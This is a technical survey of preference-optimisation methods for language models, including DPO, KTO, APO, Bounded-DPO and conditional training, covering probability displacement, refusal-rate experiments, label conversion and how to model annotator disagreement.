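Razin and colleagues tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT refuse more unsafe requests, though both models already refused most of them. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it became the chosen response. If both refused or both complied, a reward model picked the chosen one.

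Both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. DPO on these datasets lowered Llama's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on prompts held out of training. The models became less safe even though the refusal was the chosen response in every pair that contained exactly one.

Pairs of two refusals tended to have high CHES scores, as did pairs of two compliant responses. Training on either kind of pair alone lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on the full dataset. For pairs of refusals, picking the winner at random gave similar results to using the reward model's choice.

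In most of these pairs, then, the rejected response was an acceptable refusal that lost to another refusal. DPO trained against it even though it shared its most important feature, refusing, with the chosen response. Such a response is better described as a genuine alternative than as a degraded copy, and a developer who sees it that way has no reason to train against it. Treating it as a degraded copy also means assuming that the probability it loses goes to a repaired version. Here, enough of that probability went to harmful answers to more than halve Llama's refusal rate.

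Training against a rejected response can make the correct response less likely even when the rejected response is wrong, as 54 is in the apple example.

Pairs can also interfere with one another. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that updates from one pair spill over to responses with related meanings in other pairs. This could happen often in a dataset full of refusals, since refusals have similar meanings.

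### When the rejected response was already unlikely

Displacement can have causes other than similarity. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a "squeezing effect" that occurs when training lowers the probability of a response the model would hardly ever give.

Suppose a model gives four possible answers probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%. One large training step against the least likely answer, with a step size of 1, changes them to about 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The most likely answer gains probability, and the two middle answers lose it even though the step didn't target them. The same step against the most likely answer gives about 60%, 28%, 11% and 1.2%, so the other three all become more likely. Training against an unlikely rejected response can therefore make the chosen response less likely if it is one of the middle answers.

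Planted errors carry this risk because the model might never have made them itself. To reduce it, Ren and Sutherland fine-tune on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer so unlikely. This is odd if rejected responses are viewed as degraded copies, because the model has to learn the mistakes before it unlearns them.

Sampling rejected responses from the model itself reduces squeezing but does not remove the effect of similarity. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, studied GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to a question and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. In mathematics, the correct answers gained the least probability, or lost some, when the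 incorrect ones were nearly right or had the right result in the wrong format. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) finds both effects in models that use search tools. Incorrect actions lower the probability of correct ones more when the two are similar, and also when the incorrect ones are unlikely.

### Protecting the chosen response

The simplest remedy is to leave out the harmful pairs. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more, so the remedy meant discarding at least 85% of the data. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue for methods like DPO.

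Another remedy keeps all the pairs and adds a supervised term, $-\alpha \log \pi(y_c \mid x)$, which always pushes up the probability of the chosen response. In the refusal experiment this prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusal rates more. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that the term is hard to tune. With a beta of 0.1 and an $\alpha$ of 1, both common values, its push on the chosen response is at least ten times as strong as DPO's. Its push also stays constant while DPO's fades, so it can move the policy far from the reference model.

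DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a penalty only when the chosen response has become less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\hat r(x,y_c) - \hat r(x,y_r) - \lambda\max\big(0,\,-\hat r(x,y_c)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, which is negative for a response that has lost probability. Once the chosen response is back at its starting probability, the penalty is zero and the loss equals DPO's. Cho and colleagues found in a small artificial problem that DPO-Positive kept the chosen response's probability from falling but sometimes hardly raised it.

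Their own method, Bounded-DPO, limits how much the loss can gain from the rejected response. It replaces the rejected response's probability under the policy with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_r \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi(y_r \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the mixture never falls below half of the rejected response's original probability. Removing the rejected response completely can therefore only double the ratio of chosen to rejected probability in the loss, and any further improvement has to come from the chosen response. For a single pair, as long as each step lowers the loss, this also guarantees

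$$\pi(y_c \mid x) \;\geq\; (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)$$

so the chosen response keeps at least half of its original probability.

Cho and colleagues compared these methods on following instructions (IFEval) and on school mathematics (GSM8K), using Qwen2.5 models:

| Method | Instructions, 0.5B model | Instructions, 7B model | Mathematics, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
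| DPO with supervised term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO came first each time, but the margins are small and each figure comes from one training run. The experiment also used ordinary preference pairs, so it does not test near-copies in particular.

None of these losses protects an acceptable rejected response. For a single pair, Bounded-DPO's loss is lowest when the chosen response has a probability of 1 and the rejected one has a probability of 0, which would be the wrong outcome if both were good refusals.

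### When the chosen response should fall

The remedies so far assume that the chosen response should become more likely, but D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe a case where it shouldn't. Suppose the chosen responses score about 8 out of 10, the rejected ones 6, and the model's own answers 9. Making the chosen responses more likely would make the model worse, even though every label is correct.

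They therefore propose two versions of Anchored Preference Optimization (APO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c)\big) + \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c)\big) - \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c) - \hat r(x,y_r)\big)$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, which suits a model whose outputs are worse than the chosen responses. APO-down lowers both probabilities, but lowers the rejected response's more, which suits a model whose outputs are already better than the chosen responses.

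The experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct mostly fit this rule. Models weaker than Llama wrote about 80% of the chosen responses in the dataset of judged answers from other models. On that dataset, APO-down raised the MixEval-Hard score by 2.70 points at its best checkpoint, compared with 0.80 for APO-zero. On the revised pairs from CLAIR, whose chosen responses improve on the model's own, APO-zero did best and APO-down lowered the score by 1.05 points. DPO doesn't specify either direction. It behaved like APO-zero early in training and like APO-down later, which may explain why it gained so little on the CLAIR pairs.

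The Stronger Preferred pairs, whose chosen responses GPT-4-turbo wrote from scratch, were an exception. These responses were also better than the model's own, but APO-zero lowered the score by 1.70 points, even though it pushed the likelihood of each response in the right direction.

Giving each response its own term in the loss does not remove gradient coupling either. In experiments by Chen, Wu and colleagues, Mistral-7B averaged only 16.5 when trained with DDRO, another loss with separate terms. Adding reward calibration raised the average to 36.3.

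### When close pairs help

Close pairs helped most when the chosen response was a real improvement on the rejected one and the loss raised the chosen response's probability. CLAIR with APO-zero met both conditions. The pairs of refusals met neither, since the labels carried almost no information about safety and DPO did not keep the chosen response's probability from falling.

Pairs with a small quality gap can be poor training data even when the two texts look quite different. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference between the two responses' ratings and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Results got worse as the difference shrank. *Olmo 3* also reports that its first judged pairs gave no gains or even did harm. The team suspected that most of the models in their pool were so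 capable that the chosen and rejected responses offered little meaningful contrast.

Pang and colleagues used DPO for the pairs with a clear difference in rating, then fine-tuned the model on the chosen responses from the pairs with closer ratings. This beat ordinary DPO on three benchmarks. It also fits the view that rejected responses are genuine alternatives, because the model learns from a good answer without training against another that may be nearly as good.

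However, training without making rejected responses less likely can hurt performance. When Deng and colleagues trained a 1.5B mathematics model with GRPO on only its correct answers, average performance was 1.3% lower than with both correct and incorrect answers. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) also suggests that making rejected responses less likely may help DPO generalize better than supervised fine-tuning.

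Deng and colleagues instead reduced the penalty on selected tokens in incorrect answers. Their method uses the correct answers in a group to find the tokens whose penalties most lower the probability of those correct answers. Many of these tokens matched key reasoning steps in the correct answers. The change improved math results for models with 0.5B to 3B parameters.

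## Labelling a response bad without a comparison: KTO and conditional training

A user who clicks thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer judges that response without comparing it to another. DPO can't use that click because its loss needs a pair of responses. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a loss that trains on single responses, each labeled desirable or undesirable. Code test results naturally take this form, since a program either passes its tests or fails them. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on KTO to train models that write code.

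KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) is named after the psychologists who developed prospect theory, an account of how people value uncertain gains and losses. In this theory, people judge an outcome against a reference point, each further gain adds less value than the one before, and losses count for more than gains. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiments with money, the median person weighed a loss 2.25 times as heavily as a gain of the same size.

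### The KTO loss step by step

KTO begins with the implied reward of a response, which is DPO's implicit reward without beta:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

It then compares this reward with a reference point, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the reference model:

$$z_0 = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(y' \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\big]$$

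This divergence is the average implied reward of the policy's own responses. A response is therefore above the reference point if training has raised its log-probability by more than that average.

The value function turns the distance from the reference point into a number:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

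The loss for one example is $\lambda_D - v$ if it is labelled desirable and $\lambda_U - v$ if it is labelled undesirable. Suppose beta is 0.1, both weights are 1 and the reference point is 2. A response with an implied reward of 12 has a loss of 0.27 if it is desirable and 0.73 if it is undesirable. With an implied reward of −8, the two losses swap.

Calculating the reference point exactly would require many fresh samples from the policy, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead pair each response in the current batch with the wrong prompt, so that the question about the salty sea might go with a poem about a goldfish. They average the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs, replace a negative average with zero, and treat the result as a constant during training. The reference point is meant to stop the model from making a desirable response more likely in ways that also move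 it far from the reference model. When that happens, the reference point rises too and the value hardly improves. Without the reference point, one 7B model scored 4.0 points lower on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, and 3.6 points lower on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ control how much desirable and undesirable examples count. Both are 1 by default, so standard KTO has no loss aversion, despite being named after Kahneman and Tversky. When one label is more common, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that the desirable examples together count between 1 and 1.5 times as much as the undesirable ones. They suppose that most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones, and suggest giving the undesirable examples more total weight for tasks such as preventing toxic language.

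Each training step raises the log-probability of a desirable response, or lowers that of an undesirable one, in proportion to

$$\lambda\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\big(1 - \sigma(\beta z)\big), \qquad z = r_\theta(x,y) - z_0$$

The part after $\lambda\beta$ is 0.25 at the reference point and shrinks toward zero on both sides of it.

### From "worse than" to "undesirable"

Most public feedback datasets contain pairs, so Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair into a desirable response and an undesirable one. They call this a naive assumption, made for simplicity, and expect a more careful conversion to work better.

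Splitting a preference pair into one good and one bad response adds information that the comparison didn't contain. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry preferences and the best policy unchanged, but Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, in their model, it changes the value people get from the responses. Maximizing the likelihood of preferences is therefore not the same as maximizing that value. They use this to argue for KTO over DPO, but it also counts against splitting pairs, because labels derived from comparisons can't show whether a response is good if the comparisons themselves don't.

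Suppose a model answers "Why is the sea salty?" in one of three ways. Answer A would score 9 out of 10, answer B would score 7, and a poor answer would score 3. The model assigns a probability of 25% to each of A and B, and 50% to the poor answer. A judge compares A with B and prefers A, so the conversion labels B undesirable. The table shows the effect of one large training step under two sets of labels, with a step size of 1 for each label.

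| Labels | Answer A | Answer B | Poor answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| A desirable, B undesirable | 53% | 7% | 39% |
| A and B both desirable | 41% | 41% | 18% |

With the converted labels, most of A's gain comes from B, and the model still gives the poor answer 39% of the time. Labelling both good answers desirable cuts that to 18%.

A first DPO step on the same pair would move the probabilities in the same direction as the converted labels, because every implicit reward starts at zero. The two methods diverge later. Suppose training on other prompts has raised the probabilities of both good answers, giving them implicit rewards (beta included) of 4 for A and 1 for B, while the reference point is still zero. A's lead of 3 reduces the pair's weight in DPO from 0.5 to 0.05, so DPO almost stops lowering B. In KTO, B's weight has only dropped from 0.25 to 0.20,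 because B is labelled undesirable and is still above the reference point. DPO can therefore leave a good runner-up more likely than it was at the start, while KTO keeps lowering its probability.

### How well KTO has worked

In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO and DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged each model's answers against those in the fine-tuning data. After supervised fine-tuning, the two methods did about equally well. Without it, KTO did better on the Llama models, where DPO tended to produce long, rambling answers with invented conversations. An independent comparison, *Insights into Alignment* (2024), found that KTO, unlike DPO, did about as well without supervised fine-tuning as with it on a test of conversation.

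The largest difference was in mathematics. A fine-tuned 7B model scored 40.0% on GSM8K after DPO and 53.5% after KTO on the same data. In 214 comparisons with the dataset's answers, people preferred the KTO model's answer 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's answer 62.1% of the time.

Ethayarajh and colleagues then tested whether KTO depended on having both halves of each pair. They randomly discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples but kept all the undesirable ones, leaving as many as ten undesirable responses for each desirable one. To compensate, they raised the weight on desirable examples to 13.33. The resulting Llama-7B model still beat one trained with DPO on the full dataset. In another test, they kept only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. KTO again did better than DPO, with a win rate of 63.1% compared with 60.0%.

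These experiments show that KTO doesn't need a rejected response to be paired with another answer during training. But a judge had still compared each rejected response with another answer before the researchers discarded that answer, so the experiments don't show that the rejected response deserved the label "undesirable".

Later comparisons have been less favorable. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on school mathematics, using the same software and data for every method and changing only the loss. Accuracy on GSM8K was as follows:

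| Model size | Before training | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.6% | 34.0% | 33.8% |
| 1.5B | 31.2% | 49.1% | 51.2% |
| 3B | 10.7% | 14.4% | 15.3% |
| 7B | 75.8% | 83.9% | 80.2% |

The 3B scores are low because that model often gave its answers in the wrong format. KTO's lead at 1.5B is about as large as the variation between its own training runs, and DPO is ahead at 7B. Li also tested 20 versions of DPO at 1.5B, including KTO, and none beat the original by a statistically significant margin. The choice of method made almost no difference on harder mathematics or general knowledge.

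KTO is still used where DPO does harm. *Bathys* (2026), a report on models that search the web for hard-to-find facts, compares the two methods after supervised fine-tuning. On 200 questions, DPO lowered a 9B model's accuracy from 53.5% to 49.5%, while KTO raised it to 57.0%. For a 27B model, DPO lowered accuracy by 1.5 points and KTO raised it by 1.5, so the two results differ by only six questions. DPO may fail in such cases because the responses it compares are too similar. Right and wrong calls to a software tool, for example, can differ in a single value, and *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) attributes DPO's failure on its own data to this similarity.

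*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) criticizes KTO for needing an extra setting and for treating part of its loss as a constant, which could in principle stop training from converging. Its proposed alternative beat KTO on a public dataset of dialogues.

Two of KTO's developers have since revised its theory. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, point out that the original version took only the value function from prospect theory and ignored how people misjudge probabilities, for example by overestimating the chance of extreme outcomes. They also found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a win rate 1.3 to 1.6 times as high after training on fresh samples of its own as after training on a fixed set of other models' responses, whether the loss was DPO, KTO or GRPO.

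Liu and colleagues closed this gap by repeatedly replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and limiting how much a change in any one token's probability could count. With the updated reference, the implied reward measures change since a recent step rather than since the start of training. Training on the fixed responses still gave worse results unless they were reasonably likely under the starting model.

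### Examples that KTO ignores

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that KTO's update for an example tends to zero as its implied reward becomes very large or very negative. Suppose beta is 0.1, the reference point is zero and the log-probability of a desirable response has fallen by 50 since the start of training. The response's weight in the update is then 0.007, compared with 0.25 at the reference point, so KTO does little to raise its probability. DPO, by contrast, gives the most weight to the pairs that the policy ranks most wrongly.

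KTO's value function limits updates on examples that conflict strongly with the rest of the data. The KTO paper argues that this is useful because real feedback is noisy. If a response is labeled desirable but everything else in the data has pushed its probability down, the label may well be a mistake. In the paper's experiments, replacing the value function with one that keeps making large updates on such examples, as DPO does, lowered the 7B model's GSM8K score from 53.5% to 42.5%.

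They also acknowledge that a difficult example may be correct and necessary, in which case KTO learns too little from it. They suggest a lower beta and more passes over the data. A lower beta makes the weight shrink more slowly, so at a beta of 0.01 the response in the example would have a weight of 0.235.

KTO cannot distinguish a wrong label from a sincere but unusual one, whatever the value of beta. Suppose most users dislike answers in verse and a few love them. Training on the majority's labels lowers the probability of verse in general, so a poem that one of the few marked as desirable gets a very negative implied reward. KTO then gives that label as little weight as an accidental click. At the start of training, however, every implied reward is zero, so KTO starts ignoring examples only after training on others has changed the policy.

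### When labels contradict each other

A second theorem concerns two responses to one prompt, A and B, when a share $p$ of people prefer A. After the conversion, A is desirable in a share $p$ of its copies and undesirable in the rest, and the reverse is true for B. Write $u_A$ and $u_B$ for the distances of their implied rewards from the reference point, multiplied by beta. With both weights at 1, the combined loss is

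$$1 - (2p-1)\big(\sigma(u_A) - \sigma(u_B)\big)$$

If $p$ is above one half, this falls whenever A becomes more likely or B becomes less likely. The best KTO policy therefore always gives A, whatever the reference model, the value of beta or the size of the majority.

KTO has no balancing point here because of how it weights examples. In DPO, as A's lead grows, the copies of the pair that favor A lose weight and those that favor B gain weight, until the two sides cancel. In KTO, each desirable copy of A always has the same weight as each undesirable copy, because the weighting curve is symmetric around the reference point, so the larger group determines the direction of every update.

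How strongly a DPO-trained policy favors one response over another depends partly on the reference model. If 60% of votes favor A and beta is 0.1, the trained policy will still favor B if the reference model favors B by more than 57.7 to 1. At 100 to 1, for example, the trained policy gives B 63% of the time. If the vote is 51 to 49, a reference ratio above 1.5 to 1 is enough.

Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this theorem an advantage of KTO. They recommend DPO for data with little noise and few contradictions, and KTO otherwise. They also note that most public datasets contain feedback from many people, whose preferences probably conflict. If B is a mistake, such as giving 54 as 130% of 40, a method that always gives the majority's answer is right, and DPO's dependence on the reference model is a weakness.

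If the minority is not mistaken, KTO's robustness removes an answer that some people wanted. If 60% of votes favor 1957 as the date of Malaysia's independence and 40% favor 1963, the best KTO policy never answers 1963. The same is true at 51 to 49, where DPO with a beta of 0.1 and a neutral reference model would still answer 1963 about 40% of the time. These votes are contradictory feedback, as the theorem assumes, but that does not make them noise.

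In a statement on the paper's wider impact, KTO's developers concede that settling contradictions by majority conflicts with many theories of fairness, such as that of the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how they treat the worst off. They also warn that people's preferences may grow more alike if they all use models trained this way. In KTO's defense, they argue that cheap yes-or-no feedback makes it easier to hear from groups that current datasets underrepresent and to give different users different models. That would help someone from Sarawak whose labels train a separate model, but not people who are in the minority among those labelling for the same model.

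The theorem also needs equal weights. Suppose desirable examples have a weight of 1.5 and undesirable ones a weight of 1, a ratio at the top of the recommended range, and 55% prefer A. The net upward push on A is proportional to $1.5 \times 0.55 - 0.45 = 0.375$, and that on B to $1.5 \times 0.45 - 0.55 = 0.125$, so training now raises the probability of both answers. If beta is small and the reference point stays constant, the policy ends up giving A roughly three times as often as B. At a 60 to 40 split, the pushes on B cancel, so at these weights a minority's answer gets a net upward push only if the minority is larger than 40%.

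### Training with ratings

If a judge has already rated each response, we don't need to guess its quality from a comparison. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that a pair doesn't show whether its responses are both good, both bad or one of each. A model should imitate both responses when both are good and forget both when both are bad, so DPO's contrast between them only makes sense when one is good and the other is bad.

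They propose losses that use the rating gap $g$, the chosen response's rating minus the rejected one's. Write $\Delta$ for the chosen response's lead in implied reward. One of the losses, ML-RDPO, adds a second term to DPO:

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) + \frac{(g - \beta\Delta)^2}{2V}$$

The setting $V$ is larger when the ratings are less reliable. The second term pulls the lead toward the rating gap and keeps it from growing without limit. For a single pair with $V = 1$, the lead $\beta\Delta$ settles at about 0.81 if the gap is 0.5 and at about 3.05 if the gap is 3. A runner-up nearly as good as the winner therefore keeps more of its probability than a poor answer does.

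Another of their losses, RDPO, subtracts a multiple of the gap inside the DPO formula:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Delta - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,g\Big)$$

Here $\beta_1$ is smaller when the developer trusts the ratings more. With a large gap, the chosen response must lead by more before the loss becomes small. But a gap of zero gives ordinary DPO, which still separates two equally good responses.

Viano and colleagues tested these losses on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Averaged over the three, RDPO had the highest win rate against the starting model and ML-RDPO the second highest, ahead of DPO, IPO and a method that uses only ratings. They also proved that accurate ratings let a model learn from fewer examples, and that this advantage remains when the ratings contain some error.

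Neither loss fully resolves the ambiguity they describe, because both use only the gap between the two ratings. Responses rated 9 and 7 have the same gap as responses rated 4 and 2. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest using the ratings themselves with KTO by labelling every response above some threshold desirable and every response below it undesirable, and giving extreme ratings more weight. With a threshold of 6, both responses in the first pair are desirable and both in the second are undesirable.

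### Keeping both kinds of response under different tags

Conditional training avoids lowering the rejected response at all. In its simplest form, conditional supervised fine-tuning, the developer puts a tag meaning "good" before each chosen response and one meaning "bad" before each rejected response. The model learns to imitate both:

$$-\log\pi(y_c \mid x, \text{good}) - \log\pi(y_r \mid x, \text{bad})$$

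When people use the model, the developer adds the "good" tag to every prompt.

If 60% of annotators prefer 1957 to 1963, then 60% of the responses tagged "good" are 1957 and 40% are 1963. A model that learns these proportions exactly will answer 1963 40% of the time under the "good" tag, whereas the best KTO policy with equal weights would never give that answer. The model will also reproduce annotators' mistakes. If 1% of annotators accidentally choose 54 over 52, it will give 54 in 1% of its answers, whereas a model trained using DPO with a beta of 0.1 would almost never give it.

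Ethayarajh and colleagues compared conditional fine-tuning with DPO. DPO did at least as well at every model size, though the difference was statistically significant only for models with 13 billion parameters or more.

Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*, had better results with a richer form of conditioning, in which one training text contains both responses, each with feedback in ordinary words. One text, for example, contains a question, a weak answer marked "Bad" and a strong answer marked "Good". The model learns to predict the responses but not the feedback words. Other templates put the better response first, so the model also learns to write a worse response after seeing a good one.

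Since the two responses in a pair are often similar, the model could copy the first one when predicting the second. Liu and colleagues discouraged this by hiding up to 5% of the earlier tokens at random. They trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 comparisons of answers to questions, along with public datasets of dialogues and summaries. 75 people compared its summaries of Reddit posts with those of models trained in other ways. The table gives averages over accuracy, coherence and coverage.

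| Compared with | Chain of Hindsight preferred | Other method preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 45.3% | 30.8% | 24.0% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 42.3% | 29.6% | 28.2% |
| Fine-tuning on good responses only | 44.0% | 28.2% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning with an unlikelihood term | 61.7% | 21.4% | 17.0% |

The unlikelihood term directly lowers the probability of rejected responses, with no reference model to limit the change. Chain of Hindsight beat this method by the widest margin, and in a separate test on dialogues, adding the term made ordinary fine-tuning worse. For these models, learning to write rejected responses under a label worked better than directly lowering the probability of those responses.

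Conditional fine-tuning treats the rejected response as a separate behavior, which the model learns to produce when given the "bad" tag. In the "Bad, then Good" texts of Chain of Hindsight, the rejected response is more like a first draft that the next answer improves on, which is closer to the corruption reading. The labels "good" and "bad" also suit 54 better than 1963. A neutral label naming the event the date refers to would be more accurate for 1963.

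### Whether suppression removes a behavior

Conditional training deliberately keeps the rejected behavior in the model. DPO and KTO should make it rare but may not eliminate it. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) measures how often models give advice that puts warmth ahead of the user's goal. On one group of questions, OLMo-2 7B did this 52.3% of the time both before and after supervised fine-tuning, and 13.8% of the time after DPO.

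Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined what DPO changed inside GPT-2 medium, a small 2019 model that readily continues some prompts with insults and obscenities. For each of 24,576 prompts, the chosen response was the model's ordinary continuation. The rejected response came from the same model while a toxicity classifier steered it toward offensive text, so it was a coherent behavior that no ordinary user would want.

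Part of each layer in such a model stores a large set of vectors, which the model adds to its internal state in varying amounts. Lee and colleagues found that some of these vectors make offensive words more likely. DPO cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts designed to provoke toxic text, but it hardly changed these vectors or any other part of the model. Many tiny changes together shifted the model's internal state so that it activated the toxic vectors less strongly. The researchers could restore toxicity to its original level with a small edit and no further training. They conclude that DPO bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text rather than removing it.

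Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters. To measure the role of the toxic vectors, they took each pre-DPO model and set only those vectors' activity to its post-DPO level. This produced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. About half of these shifts pushed toward toxicity, but the others outweighed them.

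When Yang and colleagues copied the activity of all the units whose shifts reduced toxicity, two of the four models became less toxic than DPO had made them, and the other two came close to DPO's level. These results correct Lee and colleagues' account of where the change happens, but are consistent with their finding that DPO barely alters the stored vectors. The stronger evidence that an ability survives DPO is that Lee and colleagues could restore the behavior, since small changes in the weights are not proof on their own. They showed this only for GPT-2 medium.

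How much this matters depends on the rejected response. A developer who wants to prevent toxic text has reason to worry if a small edit can bring it back. If the rejected response is an acceptable alternative, such as 1963, it is useful that the model retains it, because a later developer may be able to recover it for the users who want it.

More recent evidence suggests that suppression can last through further training. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) studies cases where fine-tuning a model on one behavior also brings out a second. The researchers first applied negative preference optimization, which lowers the probability of unwanted responses relative to a reference model and uses no chosen responses. Later fine-tuning still produced the behavior it targeted, but the second behavior appeared in 0% of cases. The researchers had to know the second behavior in advance, and they did not retrain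 the models on it directly, which would be a harder test of whether it was gone.

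## When people disagree about which response is better

If 60% of annotators prefer response A and 40% prefer response B, they may all share one preference but sometimes report it wrongly, or they may be two groups that want different things. DPO and KTO treat both cases the same way, although a developer would want to make B rare only if the votes for it are mistakes.

### Two accounts of a 60 to 40 vote

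Theories of random choice in economics and psychology allow for two explanations of why 60% of judgments might favor response A over response B. On the error account, A has the higher score for everyone, but each judgment is partly random, so anyone who sees the pair picks A 60% of the time. On the taste account, six people in ten always pick A and the rest always pick B, so the result of a single comparison depends only on who judges it.

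Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add people who have no preference and choose only because the form requires an answer. Their model describes each annotator by the chance of having no preference and by $m$, the chance of preferring A minus the chance of preferring B. Three quantities then describe the population:

- $\mu$ is the average of $m$.
- $\tau$ is the variance of $m$ between people, which measures persistent disagreement.
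- $\alpha$ is the average chance of having no preference.

If people without a preference pick at random, A's share of the votes is $(1+\mu)/2$. A 60% vote therefore means that $\mu$ is 0.2. Saravanan and colleagues prove that it fits every combination of the other two quantities that satisfies

$$\alpha \leq 1 - |\mu|, \qquad \tau \leq 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

Three very different populations can produce the same vote:

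| Population | Votes for A | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, gives different answers | Would choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 60% of the time | 60% | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always pick A, 40% always pick B | 60% | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always pick A, 80% have no preference | 60% | 48% | 40% | 80% |

Collecting more anonymous votes on this pair would measure the 60% more precisely, but it wouldn't rule out any of the three populations. Any test that uses only such votes to choose between two of them will be wrong at least half the time for at least one of the two.

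### What could tell the accounts apart

Asking the same people twice separates errors from stable tastes. Saravanan and colleagues show that

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two people disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one person gives two different answers. In the table, the gap is 0 for the shared preference and 48 percentage points for the two groups. The formula assumes that the two answers are independent apart from the person's own tendencies. An annotator who remembers an accidental choice and repeats it would make an error look like a taste.

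Collecting repeated judgments can still fail to reveal indecision. If everyone were undecided 80% of the time, chose at random when undecided, and preferred A otherwise, their repeated answers would differ 48% of the time, the same rate as under the error account. Offering a "no preference" option measures $\alpha$ directly.

Collecting this information for every pair would take many judgments. In Saravanan and colleagues' simulations, each question had 512 anonymous votes, up to 64 repeated judgments and up to 64 votes that allowed abstention. With all three kinds of data, a simple rule could identify when to treat disagreement as noise, when to personalize and when to ask for more information. With anonymous votes alone, the rule did little better than chance. Preference datasets usually have between one and five votes per pair, so a developer would have to combine evidence from many similar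 pairs.

Several judgments by one person on different pairs also help. An annotator who picks the shorter response in 19 pairs out of 20 is unlikely to be doing so by mistake. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that two-way comparisons are not enough to discover hidden groups of annotators. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that discovering them requires rankings of at least three responses.

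If half the population ranks coffee as iced, lukewarm, hot, and the other half ranks it in the opposite order, every pair splits 50 to 50, as it would if everyone chose at random. Full rankings would distinguish the two cases, because lukewarm coffee would never come first, whereas under random choice it would come first a third of the time.

Annotator identities don't settle the matter on their own, because people also differ in how carefully they judge. Some models give each annotator $i$ a consistency parameter $k_i$:

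$$P_i(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(k_i\,[r(A) - r(B)]\big)$$

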